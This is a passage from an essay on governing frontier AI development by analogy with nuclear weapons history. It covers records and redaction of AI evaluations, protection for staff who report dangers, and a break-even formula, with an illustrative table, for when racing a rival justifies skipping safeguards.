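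Such a rule is easy to evade because embarrassing facts are often connected to real secrets, as they were with Hanford's contaminated fish. Someone other than the company facing embarrassment has to decide whether it can publish a warning without revealing the technical detail. OpenAI's board committee for hearing disputes is a step in that direction, though it still belongs to OpenAI's foundation.

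Good records let outsiders judge these decisions later. ACHRE could establish the AEC's motives because officials had written them down and the agency had kept the documents. For AI, the equivalent records would include what models did during internal use, who waived which tests, what the risk estimates were at the time, and what objections staff raised.

Each redaction could also have an expiry date. Nuclear design secrets stay dangerous for decades, but many AI methods go out of date within a few years, so the delay could be much shorter. Under Transluce's published terms, the unredacted findings go to the board committee, with no date set for releasing them. METR (2026) set a good example when it revised its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It published both versions and explained the differences, so readers can see how its opinion changed.

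Later disclosure does not protect people while they are in danger. Utah residents, for example, did not learn of the Army's radiological tests until 1994. People who expect their records to be published may also settle sensitive matters in conversation instead of writing them down, as often happened in the Manhattan Project.

### People who refuse or report

Apollo Research's terms suggest that people who object, as Rotblat and Woodruff did, would still meet obstacles. NPR reports that if an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. The rule protects trade secrets, but it would discourage an employee who had found something the company didn't want to hear. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though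 Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, prohibits retaliation against employees who report catastrophic dangers, but it covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address such risks. An engineer in another role who noticed a danger would need other protection.

AI researchers can resign more easily than most weapons scientists could, because several companies want to hire them. But each resignation may leave the laboratory less cautious. A right to decline a particular project and keep one's job would do more to prevent this than being able to resign easily. Neither guarantees that anyone will listen to a researcher's concerns, as Woodruff found at Livermore.

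### When restraint would hand over the lead

The main objection to all these safeguards is that if the race is real, a developer that restrains itself may hand the lead to a rival that takes less care. The break-even formula shows when this would be right. Until now *R* has stood for the whole cost of the rival's victory. For a careless rival it has two parts, the harm *D* that the rival would do on purpose and the chance *p*ᵣ that its AI would cause the disaster *C* by accident:

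*R* = *D* + *p*ᵣ × *C*.

Leaving out other benefits, the break-even probability becomes

*p*\* = *q* × (*D*/*C* + *p*ᵣ).

Suppose the rival would do no deliberate harm, but its AI would have a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If a developer's haste cuts the rival's chance of winning by ten percentage points, *p*\* is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 per cent. To justify that haste by citing the rival's carelessness, the developer must therefore keep its own risk of causing a disaster to a tenth of the rival's. Being slightly more careful than the rival would be enough only if haste almost completely determined who won.

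The formula also applies to a single safeguard. In the table, *q* is how much skipping the safeguard would reduce the rival's chance of winning, and *p*\* is the largest added risk of disaster that skipping it could justify. The figures are invented.

| Situation | *q* | *D*/*C* | *p*ᵣ | *p*\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival is weeks behind and careless, and its victory would last | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
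| The same rival is a year behind | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.004 |
| The rival is weeks behind but careful, and its lead would soon fade | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.009 |
| The rival can copy the results whatever one does | 0 | any | any | 0 |

In the first row, the objection is sound unless the safeguard removes more than 12 percentage points of risk. For the objection to hold, the rival must be close enough for the delay to change who wins, it must be much less careful or intend great harm, and its lead must last. If Amodei is right about the size of the American lead, a safeguard that takes a few weeks belongs near the second row. A pause of several years, which Lifland thinks may be necessary, could belong in the first.

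Most of the safeguards above take almost no time. Keeping records, protecting staff who report dangers and letting evaluators publish would delay work by a few days at most, so *q* is close to zero for them and the race is a poor reason to refuse. They might expose useful secrets, but redaction can limit this. The objection about the race applies mainly to thresholds that would stop work, and the scheduled check on the rival is meant to test whether it holds.

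Theft could also make the lead a company gains by rushing smaller than it seems. Toby Ord, whose study of the Manhattan Project Hatz summarises, notes that Soviet spies got the project's secrets despite the security at Los Alamos. He concludes that AI companies' secrets would leak too, and that rivals would stay close behind. If he is right, a company that rushes now and plans to use its lead for safety work later may have no lead by then.

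Governments can also try to lower *p*ᵣ. Hatz describes a study by Jeffrey Ding of American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Sharing complex devices required much more trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive information. Sharing methods for controlling AI might be difficult for the same reason. But if a rival adopted them, its victory would be less dangerous, so there would be less reason to take risks to prevent it.

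A joint limit could reduce the danger further, but only if both sides think it is fair. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance, according to work by Boudreaux and colleagues covered in Hatz's review. The *Global Times* made much the same accusation against Amodei's slowdown plan.
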